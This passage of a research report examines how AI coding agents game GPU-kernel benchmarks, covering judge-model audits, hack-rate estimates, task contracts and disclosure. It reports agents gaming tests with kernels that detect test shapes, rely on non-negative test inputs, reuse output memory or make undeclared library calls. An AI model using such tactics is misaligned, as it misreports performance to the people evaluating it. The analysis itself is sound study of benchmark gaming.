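The judges agreed on 91% of the kernels, but mostly because neither found anything wrong. Both judges flagged six of the 48 kernels that at least one of them flagged. If one had flagged 14 kernels at random and the other 40, they would have overlapped on about 1.2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.18.

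The two models evidently checked for different problems. GPT-5.5's 34 solo flags mostly concern edge cases. For example, some kernels use CUDA's fmaxf function, which returns the other number when one input is NaN, whereas PyTorch's maximum returns NaN. Others leave out a tiny constant that PyTorch adds when it calculates a distance. Claude's eight solo flags are for the faulty transposed-convolution shortcuts described in the section on removed operations.

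Neither model seems to have protected its own work. Three of the six kernels that both flagged were GPT-5.5's, and one was Claude Sonnet's.

Zhang and colleagues then reviewed the six and cleared two, the kernels with fixed loop bounds. They count the other four as genuine hacks, or 0.9% of the 453. That figure depends on setting aside several of the criteria they had given the judges:

| Criterion in the judge prompt | Zhang and colleagues' own view | Kernels affected |
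|---|---|---|
| Correct "for arbitrary inputs", beyond the tested shapes | Shape specialization is legitimate | 2 cleared |
| "handles edge cases correctly" | Differences over NaN are arguable and not intentional exploitation | Most of GPT-5.5's 34 |
| Simplifications must be "algebraically valid" | Eight are invalid but stay within tolerance, and do not count as hacks | Claude's 8 |

Zhang and colleagues dismiss the edge cases on the basis of intent, which the prompt does not mention. Adding Claude's eight kernels would raise the total from four to 12, or 2.6%. Adding all 42 solo flags instead would raise it to 46, or 10.2%.

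### Whether the four hacks are hacks

Intent is also a poor fit for the four kernels they did count. The fastest is Kimi K2.6's 8.3x kernel for hinge loss, a penalty used to train classifiers. The reference takes a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix of predictions p and a list of 32,768 targets t, each 1 or −1, and calculates

mean of max(0, 1 − p_ij · t_j).

PyTorch matches the targets to the columns, but Kimi's kernel matches them to the rows, using t_i instead of t_j. With targets (1, −1) and two identical rows of predictions (1, 0), PyTorch gives 0.5 and the kernel gives 1.

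The error nearly vanishes on the benchmark's inputs. Every prediction lies between 0 and 1, so the max never takes effect, and both versions multiply the same targets by unrelated random numbers and average the results. The typical difference is 1/(n√6), or about 0.00001 for n = 32,768, far below the tolerance of 0.001. Multiplying the inputs by −1 doesn't reveal the error, because the targets change sign too and the products stay the same.

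An ordinary indexing mistake seems more likely than Zhang and colleagues' explanation, which is that Kimi exploited its knowledge of the inputs. The input-generating code creates one target per item in the batch, and each item is a row, so a programmer would expect the targets to go with the rows. PyTorch's rule for matching shapes pairs them with the columns instead, which runs without an error here only because the matrix is square. The bug may well be in the reference. Reading the right target would take almost no extra time, so Kimi had little speed to gain from the error. The kernel should fail because it does not match the reference's output, but it is weak evidence of gaming.

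The remaining three cases, described in earlier sections, are no clearer. Claude flagged the cumulative-product kernel for a wrong reason, so even a unanimous verdict can rest on a mistake. The NetVLAD shortcut is nearly always right. The LSTM kernel's speedup is only 1.02x, and Zhang and colleagues themselves call the case borderline.

The audit also left out some eligible kernels. Its 453 kernels came from five of the seven models, but KernelBench-Verified's published scores imply that at least 509 kernels from any five models met the same conditions, and about 770 from all seven. The 0.9% may not hold for the kernels left out.

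### Published transcripts in KernelBench-Hard

Finished code rarely shows what the agent intended. *KernelBench-Hard* publishes 84 agent transcripts, which record what the agent tried and in what order, along with the winning solutions and notes on reward hacking. A transcript for the hinge-loss kernel might have shown whether Kimi misread the shapes or noticed that the error would average out.

A judge model helps with the audit, though it misses some of the BF16 shortcuts described in the section on precision. Runs that exploit a rubric leak can receive the verdict "rubric_leak", which places at least part of the blame on the task. This verdict is useful for the disputes in this report, including the one over a bare call to cublasLt, because auditors can mark a score as misleading without proving that the agent meant to cheat.

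The method takes a lot of human time. Arledge, who runs the benchmark alone, sought $15,000 to operate it for six months and allotted $5,000 of that to personal time, most of it for auditing runs.

### Error rates and the final say

None of the three audits measures how many hacks it misses. Shetty and Jain tuned HackDetector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand, which can reveal false alarms but not hacks the detector missed. Zhang and colleagues overturned two of the six joint flags, but six cases are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably.

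Errors of both kinds change what a hack rate means. If a judge catches a share s of the real hacks and wrongly flags a share f of the honest solutions, then a flagged share of q implies a true rate of

h = (q − f) / (s − f).

Assuming HackDetector catches 90% of hacks, its 30% flag rate implies a true hack rate of 29% if it wrongly flags 5% of honest patches, but only 20% if it wrongly flags 15%. Gaming would be common in either case. The same uncertainty matters much more in the KernelBench-Verified audit, where GPT-5.5 flagged 8.8% of the kernels. Assuming GPT-5.5 also catches 90% of hacks, the true rate is 4.5% if it wrongly flags 5% of honest kernels and 1% if it wrongly flags 8%, so a person has to check the flags when hacks are rare.

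Tuning a judge on known examples can also make it look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge from a different application that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports better results from a test in which agents were given programming problems that were easy to cheat on. The judge model was highly effective in unambiguous cases when checked against human review, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. This suggests that judge models can be trusted to assess patches that edit the tests or hardcode the answers. It provides little evidence about how well they assess lookup tables and fixed loop bounds, which people also disagree about.

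| | HackDetector | KernelBench-Verified audit | *KernelBench-Hard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known errors | False alarms found during tuning, no published rate | 2 of 6 joint flags overturned | Judge misses some BF16 kernels |
| Cost | K readings per patch, plus hundreds of manual checks for tuning | 906 readings, plus manual review of six kernels | Judge-assisted audit of every run, with one person's time |
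| Evidence for outsiders | Evaluation logs and transcripts | Full judge prompt, counts and excerpts from the six kernels | Transcripts, winning solutions and annotations |
| Final say | Majority of GPT-5's verdicts | The researchers | Arledge |

The GSO team released its logs and transcripts in December 2025, so outsiders can read the same patches themselves or give them to another judge. Any audit that depends on a commercial model is harder to repeat exactly, because the company may change or withdraw the model.

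The two research teams also combine verdicts differently. HackDetector needs only a majority of readings by one model, GPT-5, so any consistent bias in that model affects the adjusted score. Zhang and colleagues treated a kernel as a possible hack only if two different models agreed. That rule makes one model's mistakes less likely to count against legitimate kernels, but it also let through the eight convolution kernels that only Claude had caught.

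## Using the task's wording and the intended deployment to decide

The dispute over fixed loop bounds in KernelBench-Verified showed that people who agree about what a kernel does can still disagree about what the task was. Only the task's wording can settle such a dispute, or the user's plans for the code if the wording doesn't.

### Six terms of a task

An instruction such as "make this layer faster and keep its outputs the same" leaves at least six terms open to interpretation. The exact wordings below are only examples, and a different one could reverse the verdict.

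| Term | Vague wording | Exact wording | Effect on a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function and valid inputs | "Match the reference" | "Match it for all finite inputs and any trained weights" | Returning zeros on problem 23 becomes a wrong answer |
| Precision | "Outputs must be close" | "Multiply in TF32 or better and add in FP32" | A BF16 multiplication within the tolerance becomes a violation |
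| Permitted means | "Write an optimized kernel" | "Use any library, but say which steps it performs" | A declared cuBLAS call becomes an ordinary choice |
| Baseline | "Beat PyTorch" | "Beat torch.compile with TF32 on" | The 8.5x GELU kernel may have a speedup of only about 1x |
| Workload | "Make it fast" | "Be faster for every supported parameter value" | Opus's sumcheck kernel fails, because it ran at 0.90x on the held-out case |
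| Side costs | Not mentioned | "Use no more peak memory than the original" | 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels in KernelBench-Verified fail |

In FlashInfer-Bench, Xing and colleagues allow no optional inputs or switches in a task. The reference code contains the default behavior, so the solver must reproduce it, and any other behavior needs a separate task.

Some functions have no single right output. A language model picks its next word at random from a list of probabilities, so two correct sampling kernels can return different words. For these kernels, Xing and colleagues specify the distribution instead. They run the kernel many times and compare the observed frequencies f with the intended probabilities q:

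distance = ½ · Σᵢ |fᵢ − qᵢ|

The kernel passes if the distance is below a threshold and it never picks a word that the settings exclude.

A task's wording can leave a loophole even when it gives exact numbers. For low-precision kernels, Xing and colleagues require only a set share of the output values, for example 95%, to meet the tolerance. Taken literally, this rule lets the remaining values be off by any finite amount, so a kernel that got the last 200 of 4,096 columns completely wrong could pass.

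### The two divisions of MLPerf

MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark of how fast computers run trained AI models, deals with several of these disputes by splitting its entries into two divisions. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, entrants in both divisions may rewrite the reference implementation. The Closed division requires the same model as the reference, so that people can compare hardware or software frameworks "apples-to-apples". The Open division allows a different model or retraining.

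Dell Technologies, which entered the Closed division in an earlier round, gives more detail on the rules at that time:

| | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Equivalent to the reference | Any, including a retrained one |
| Accuracy | Must meet the benchmark's target | No minimum, but entrants must report it |
| Lower precision | Calibration allowed, retraining forbidden | Both allowed |

Calibration means running sample data through the network to choose scale factors for a low-precision format. Closed entrants can therefore lower the precision if the whole model stays accurate enough. For a user, whole-model accuracy is a better test than a tolerance on each operation, because the tolerance study found that the same small error can be harmless in one layer and severely damaging in another.

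One version of MLPerf's inference rules also bans systems that "detect and behave differently for benchmarks", along with any implementation that encodes information about the content of the input dataset. GPT-5.5's 374x ReLU kernel would break both rules, because it checks for the test's dimensions and relies on the test values being non-negative. The loop that stops at 64 channels would break neither, because the number of channels is a property of the network, not the data. Read literally, though, the second rule would also forbid calibration, whose scale factors record the typical range of the data, so the rules need an explicit exception to allow it.

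MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also restrict what entrants may claim. Anyone who compares two results must state differences in division, version, scenario and number of chips. A comparison between divisions must also identify the ways in which the Open result would not qualify for Closed. An entrant in the Open division may triple the speed by switching to a smaller model, but would mislead people by presenting the result as evidence of a faster computer.

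MLPerf is little help in disputes over authorship. Its purpose is to compare platforms, and a vendor's library is part of the platform, so it doesn't matter for that purpose who wrote the matrix multiplication.

### Contracts for single kernels

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, write such terms for individual kernels. Their contract for a task states the valid inputs, the reference, the library routines that may compute on the kernel's behalf, and how to time the result. A kernel k meets the contract for task t only if it satisfies three obligations:

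clean_t(k) = S_t(k) ∧ I_t(k) ∧ M_t(k)

The optimized code's outputs must match the reference on valid inputs. If the task demands a custom kernel, the code must not use undeclared library calls for the core work. The measured time must cover all the work that produces the output.

A list of banned functions can't enforce the second obligation, because the same call to a library's addition routine may be the whole task in one case and a permitted last step in another. Li and colleagues instead replace the library routine's result with random noise and run the program again. If the final output changes, the program depends on that routine, and the contract determines whether that is allowed. They also compare the names of the GPU routines the program launches with a list of 23,666 names from cuBLAS and cuDNN, which catches calls that bypass PyTorch.

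An audit of 716 kernels reached a verdict on 569 of them, passing 172 and failing 397. Six existing checkers were then assessed against these verdicts. Depending on the checker, 51.7% to 66.9% of the kernels it accepted, counting only those with a verdict, had failed the audit. The checkers also wrongly rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the kernels that passed.

The high failure rates come mostly from one clause that Li and colleagues added. For the two main collections, CUDA-L1 and Sakana AI's archive, they required every kernel to do its core work itself, although they acknowledge that the original prompts contained no general ban on libraries. Among the accepted kernels in these collections, 52–68% showed evidence of forbidden library work, depending on the checker, and only 4–10% showed evidence of a wrong output. Most of the failing kernels would pass under a contract that allowed libraries.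 Human reviewers, who accepted library calls if the code declared them, put the failure rate at 44–52%, compared with 56–71% in the audit.

*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, studies a different part of the contract: whether a kernel meets its replacement obligations, meaning everything it must do to stand in for the original code. Of 838 published CUDA kernels, 548 passed an initial test on five random inputs. More varied tests found FP32 failures in 136 of those 548. Another 362 failed only when the tests switched to FP16 or BF16, and 359 of these did not run at all in the new format, rather than returning wrong numbers.

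Most of the publishers had never promised support for FP16 or BF16. So 25% of accepted kernels fall short if the contract covers only FP32, and 91% do if it also requires those two formats. Failure to run is also a mild fault, since the user finds out immediately.

Whether some of the 136 FP32 failures count as failures also depends on the contract. One ReLU kernel writes its result over the input, which is harmless if the caller no longer needs the input. Another kernel adds 10⁻¹² before taking a reciprocal square root, so it returns finite numbers where the reference returns infinity, which many users would prefer.

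Another case in *KernelMutate* shows that the contract also has to specify which code must run. One submission for the image network MobileNet passed 24 tests, but the tested function called only PyTorch and never used the custom kernel in the same file. When Li and colleagues connected the kernel, it returned a tensor of the wrong shape and the next layer crashed.

### Which properties a user needs

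In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (August 2026) checked every kernel against one fixed list of properties. They took 2,638 Triton kernels from the public training data for Dr. Kernel. The data do not record whether a kernel was correct, so they treated a recorded speedup as evidence that the kernel had passed the original check. Ten of their twelve properties applied to these kernels, and 62.1% violated at least one.

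Their main finding is that 39.5% of the kernels had faults that would count as errors at any tolerance. For example, some gave different outputs on repeated runs, and some turned a NaN into an ordinary number. The test for the second fault puts NaNs and infinities into the input and checks that the kernel's output has them in the same places as the reference output. Without this test, the figure falls from 39.5% to 8.7%.

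Shah and Shrestha defend the test because each kernel is offered as a replacement for a particular PyTorch module, so it should treat NaNs as the module does. This argument is strong for anyone training a model. When they trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model, one parameter drifted until the internal values grew without limit, and a NaN around step 250 revealed the fault. A kernel that hid NaNs would have let the training continue on corrupted numbers. The argument is weaker for a service that checks for NaNs before and after the kernel runs.

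Other properties on the list also matter only to some users. The rates below include only kernels to which the property applied.

| Property | Kernels that fail | Who needs it | Who can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaNs and infinities carry through | 34.2% | Anyone training or debugging a model | A service that checks for them elsewhere |
| Correct on extreme inputs, such as all zeros or values around 10⁶ | 23.6% | A general library | A service whose data never come near them |
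| Works at other shapes | 18.1% | A general library | A service with fixed shapes |
| Adds FP16 inputs in FP32 | 13.8% | Users with long sums | Users with short sums of similar values |
| Works in FP32, FP16 and BF16 | 11.3% | A library for mixed-precision programs | A service that uses one format |
| Handles the tiniest numbers as the reference does | 9.3% | Some scientific programs | Most neural networks |
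| Gives identical output on every run | 4.9% | Anyone who must reproduce results exactly | Users who accept small rounding differences |

Even a fault that involves no tolerance can depend on the user. One matrix-multiplication kernel has a recorded speedup of 4.04x because it returns the same piece of memory every time:

```python
a = kernel(x1)
b = kernel(x2)    # a now holds the result for x2 as well
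```

Because the kernel reuses its output memory, a program that stores the results in a list would end up with many copies of the last one. The answers would still be right if the program used each result before the next call, and programs that replay CUDA graphs reuse output memory this way on purpose. The kernel is a bad replacement for the PyTorch operation, but it could be a sound part of a program written to use it this way.

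Shah and Shrestha also manually examined 31 kernels that the usual test accepted and theirs rejected. They judged 16 to be broken outright, eight to have real errors whose importance depended on the tolerance, and seven to be out of scope. The 39.5% figure is therefore good evidence that the usual test misses many departures from the reference, but it does not mean that 39.5% of these kernels would fail in any given program.

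### What the deployment adds

When a company asks a solver to make its service faster, the request may not mention sizes or number formats, but records of the service's traffic can supply many of the missing details. Xing and colleagues built their test cases from such records. They ran three language models in the serving engine SGLang on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and recorded the kernel calls, which gave them 41 kernel tasks with 1,600 workloads. They kept the actual input values where those affect speed or correctness, and otherwise kept only the shapes. A service that mostly summarizes long documents would need its own recording, because its inputs would be much longer.

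Their software can also insert a new kernel into a running engine. It looks up the input's shape in an index and calls the fastest kernel that has passed the checks for that shape, which takes 1–2 microseconds per call. They tested it with a normalization kernel in Llama-3.1-8B. With 64 requests at a time, the results were:

| Kernel | Time per call | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Existing FlashInfer kernel | 0.0112 ms | 934 ms |
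| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 ms | 939 ms |
| Written by GPT-5 | 0.0247 ms | 1,055 ms |

Xing and colleagues conclude that a kernel's efficiency carries over directly to the whole system. The kernels rank the same by time per call and by time per request, but the differences are not proportional. GPT-5's kernel takes 0.0135 milliseconds longer per call than the existing one and adds 121 milliseconds per request. At that rate, Gemini's kernel should add 43 milliseconds per request, but it adds only 5. Each figure is an average over only four requests, so chance may explain part of the mismatch. In any case, an engineer should measure the whole service before replacing a kernel, and at this batch size should keep the existing one.

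Companies that run their own kernels have good reason to specialize them. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes an automated system that writes and validates specialized kernels for inference. In a service, such a kernel only has to cover the inputs the service receives, though people may argue about whether it is too narrow on a benchmark.

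The deployment also determines whether a kernel's extra memory use matters. A language model stores data about every token of a conversation to refer back to, and for Llama-3.1-8B in BF16 this takes 128 kilobytes per token. A kernel that needs an extra gigabyte of working memory therefore takes the space of about 8,000 tokens. If the GPU's memory is already full, the service has to handle fewer conversations at once, and the faster kernel may lower the service's total output. If half the memory is free, the extra gigabyte has no such effect.

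Whether the work was worth doing depends on how long the code will run. If the optimization costs as much as C hours of GPU time and makes the program s times as fast, it pays for itself after

T = C / (1 − 1/s)

hours of the original program's running time. With C = 12 and s = 1.8, for example, T is 27 hours, the same as METR's average estimate for o3-mini. If the kernel accounts for only 5% of a service's GPU time, the service has to run for 540 hours instead. A service with 100 GPUs gets there in less than six hours, but a researcher who runs the program once never does. The kernel and its measured speedup are the same in both cases.

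### One kernel under three tasks

The following layer multiplies 64 inputs by a 4096×4096 weight matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU. The reference does everything in FP32. The new version converts the weights to BF16 once, leaves the multiplication to cuBLAS and performs the last two steps in a custom kernel written for this size:

```python
class FastLayer(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, weight, bias):              # both FP32
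        super().__init__()
        self.weight16 = weight.bfloat16()          # converted once
        self.bias = bias

    def forward(self, x):                          # x: 64 x 4096, FP32
        h = x.bfloat16() @ self.weight16.T         # PyTorch calls cuBLAS
        return bias_relu_64x4096(h, self.bias)     # the author's kernel
```

On an H200, the multiplication takes at least 32 microseconds in FP32, where arithmetic limits it. In TF32 and BF16 the limit is the time needed to read the weights, which is at least 14 microseconds for 67 megabytes in TF32 and 7 microseconds for 34 megabytes in BF16. Most of the possible speedup therefore comes from the number format, and little from the author's own kernel.

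| Feature | Test of kernel-writing skill | Service with fixed shapes | General library |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS call | No credit for the multiplication | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| BF16 | Only if the task allows it | Acceptable if the model's answers stay good enough | Only if the caller asks for it |
| One input size | Acceptable if the task fixes the size | Acceptable | Needs a general version as well |
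| Weights converted once | Acceptable if the weights stay fixed | Acceptable | Wrong after a weight update |

The layer is a valid program, but it is weak evidence of skill because its author wrote only the bias and ReLU steps and called cuBLAS for the matrix multiplication. It fails if the rules require handwritten multiplication. In FlashInfer-Bench, agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also called cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, and their code matched or beat the baseline. Xing and colleagues recommend restricting library access while a model is learning and lifting the restriction when people use the model to make code fast. Under that advice, the layer's cuBLAS call would earn no reward in training but would be the right choice once the model is in use.

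The service can still handle smaller batches. If only 10 requests are waiting, it can fill the other 54 rows with zeros, which adds almost no time because reading the weights takes most of the time either way. Deleting the original weights halves the memory for this layer, but keeping both copies raises it by half.

The speedup is harder to establish. If the service already runs the layer in BF16 through cuBLAS, the only gain left is from fusing the last two steps. A benchmark that runs the layer repeatedly may also overstate the speed, because the H200's 50-megabyte cache can hold much of the BF16 weight matrix from one run to the next. In the service, other layers run between those runs and push the weights out of the cache.

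Users of a library may train the layer, and the new version then fails in two ways. After a weight update, it keeps using the old BF16 weights and returns outdated answers without an error. Training also cannot adjust the original weights, because the forward pass never uses them. Shah and Shrestha include correct gradients among their twelve properties, but they could not test for them on the 2,638 kernels, which only compute outputs. The library version therefore needs considerably more code to support training, and its speedup should cover the range of sizes that users bring.

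### When the wording and the purpose conflict

A task's wording sometimes allows a shortcut that its purpose rules out. If a prompt requires only that outputs match the reference on the supplied inputs, and none of those inputs is negative, a ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged meets the requirement. But the person who set the task wanted a faster ReLU and would reject the kernel on learning how it works. People rarely list every shortcut they would object to, so a gap in the wording is weak evidence of permission.

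The solver should follow the task's wording when it forbids an option that seems better for the deployment. Suppose a team with a slow service asks for a handwritten CUDA kernel and forbids libraries, but the solver finds that cuBLAS would be faster. The solver should still follow the ban, because the team may plan to move to a chip without cuBLAS or may have another reason it didn't explain. The solver can mention the faster option and let the team decide.

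This shouldn't make solvers too timid. Most tasks don't mention fusion or loop unrolling, but a solver can assume permission for them because they keep the function the same for every valid input and usually take nothing away from the user. A solver needs clearer permission to give up something the user might value, such as accuracy, generality or memory.

Auditors can also create a conflict by applying terms that the solver never saw, such as the ban on libraries in *KernelAudit*. A company could reasonably use that ban to decide which kernels to accept, but violating it is no evidence that the model cheated. Li and colleagues themselves say that their labels concern compliance with a policy, not intent.

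If the solver doesn't know how people will use the code, it can sometimes let the program decide. The example layer could check its assumptions each time it runs:

```python
def layer(x):
    if x.shape == (64, 4096) and weight._version == copied_version:
        return fast_layer(x)
    return original_layer(x)
```

PyTorch increases the `_version` counter when ordinary code changes a tensor in place, so the second condition catches most weight updates. Both checks take almost no time. Checking the input for NaNs would take longer, because the program would have to read every value. The program can't check whether the user accepts BF16.

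The fallback makes the precision problem worse. A batch of 64 runs in BF16 and a batch of 63 runs in FP32, so the answer to one request could change slightly depending on how many other requests arrive at the same time. Using FP32 in both branches is the safer default.

On a benchmark, the solver usually can't ask questions or submit two versions. A careful solver therefore submits the version that is valid under every plausible reading of the task, which may score lower than a riskier one. Task setters who leave the terms vague thus reward solvers who take the risk.

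Strict terms can also leave many tasks without a kernel. In *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing one kernel to deliver for each of 232 tasks. The existing checkers delivered a kernel for 40–91% of the tasks, and human reviewers judged 15–41% of those kernels unsafe. Requiring a pass on all three obligations cut the unsafe deliveries to one or two, but left only 62 tasks (27%) with a kernel. Many of the others got none because the audit lacked the evidence to clear a candidate. Only six tasks got a kernel with a confirmed speedup. A company running a payment system might accept fewer kernels in exchange for safety, but a researcher looking for ideas probably wouldn't.

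### What disclosure settles

A solver can prevent many of these disputes with a few lines of comment. For the example layer, with an invented speedup, they might read:

```python
# Inputs: 64 x 4096 only. Weights must not change after loading.
# Multiplication: cuBLAS, in BF16. The reference uses FP32.
# Memory: adds 34 MB unless the caller deletes the FP32 weights.
# Speed: 1.3x against torch.compile with TF32, on an H200.
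```

With these lines, a user who needs FP32 knows not to install the layer, and the author is not passing off NVIDIA's multiplication as original work.

In one *KernelAudit* case, a handwritten program for part of a Llama model, taken from robust-kbench, spends 99.6% of its GPU time in three cuBLAS calls and the other 0.4% in its custom kernel. All six checkers accepted the program, but the audit failed it for not doing its own core work. Both human reviewers passed it because the words "unchanged GEMMs" (matrix multiplications) made clear to readers that the multiplications came from a library. Everyone agreed about what the program did. The declaration answers any charge of deception, but the program should still be rejected if the task requires handwritten matrix multiplication.

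People also disagree about what counts as a declaration. Two reviewers in the same study independently examined 120 kernels and agreed on the question of delegated work in 80% of cases (Cohen's kappa = 0.58). A task setter can avoid some of this disagreement by saying where the declaration must appear and what it must cover.

A declaration also has no effect if nobody acts on it. A harness that compares outputs and running times ignores comments, so a leaderboard would still show the full speedup and training would still reward the method. MLPerf's divisions are more effective because a retrained model appears in a separate category, and anyone who compares it with a Closed result has to explain the difference.

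The solver also can't disclose an assumption it doesn't know about. An honest list of limits for Gemini's lookup-proof kernel would have left out its faulty constant, so a user still needs tests on inputs the solver did not choose.
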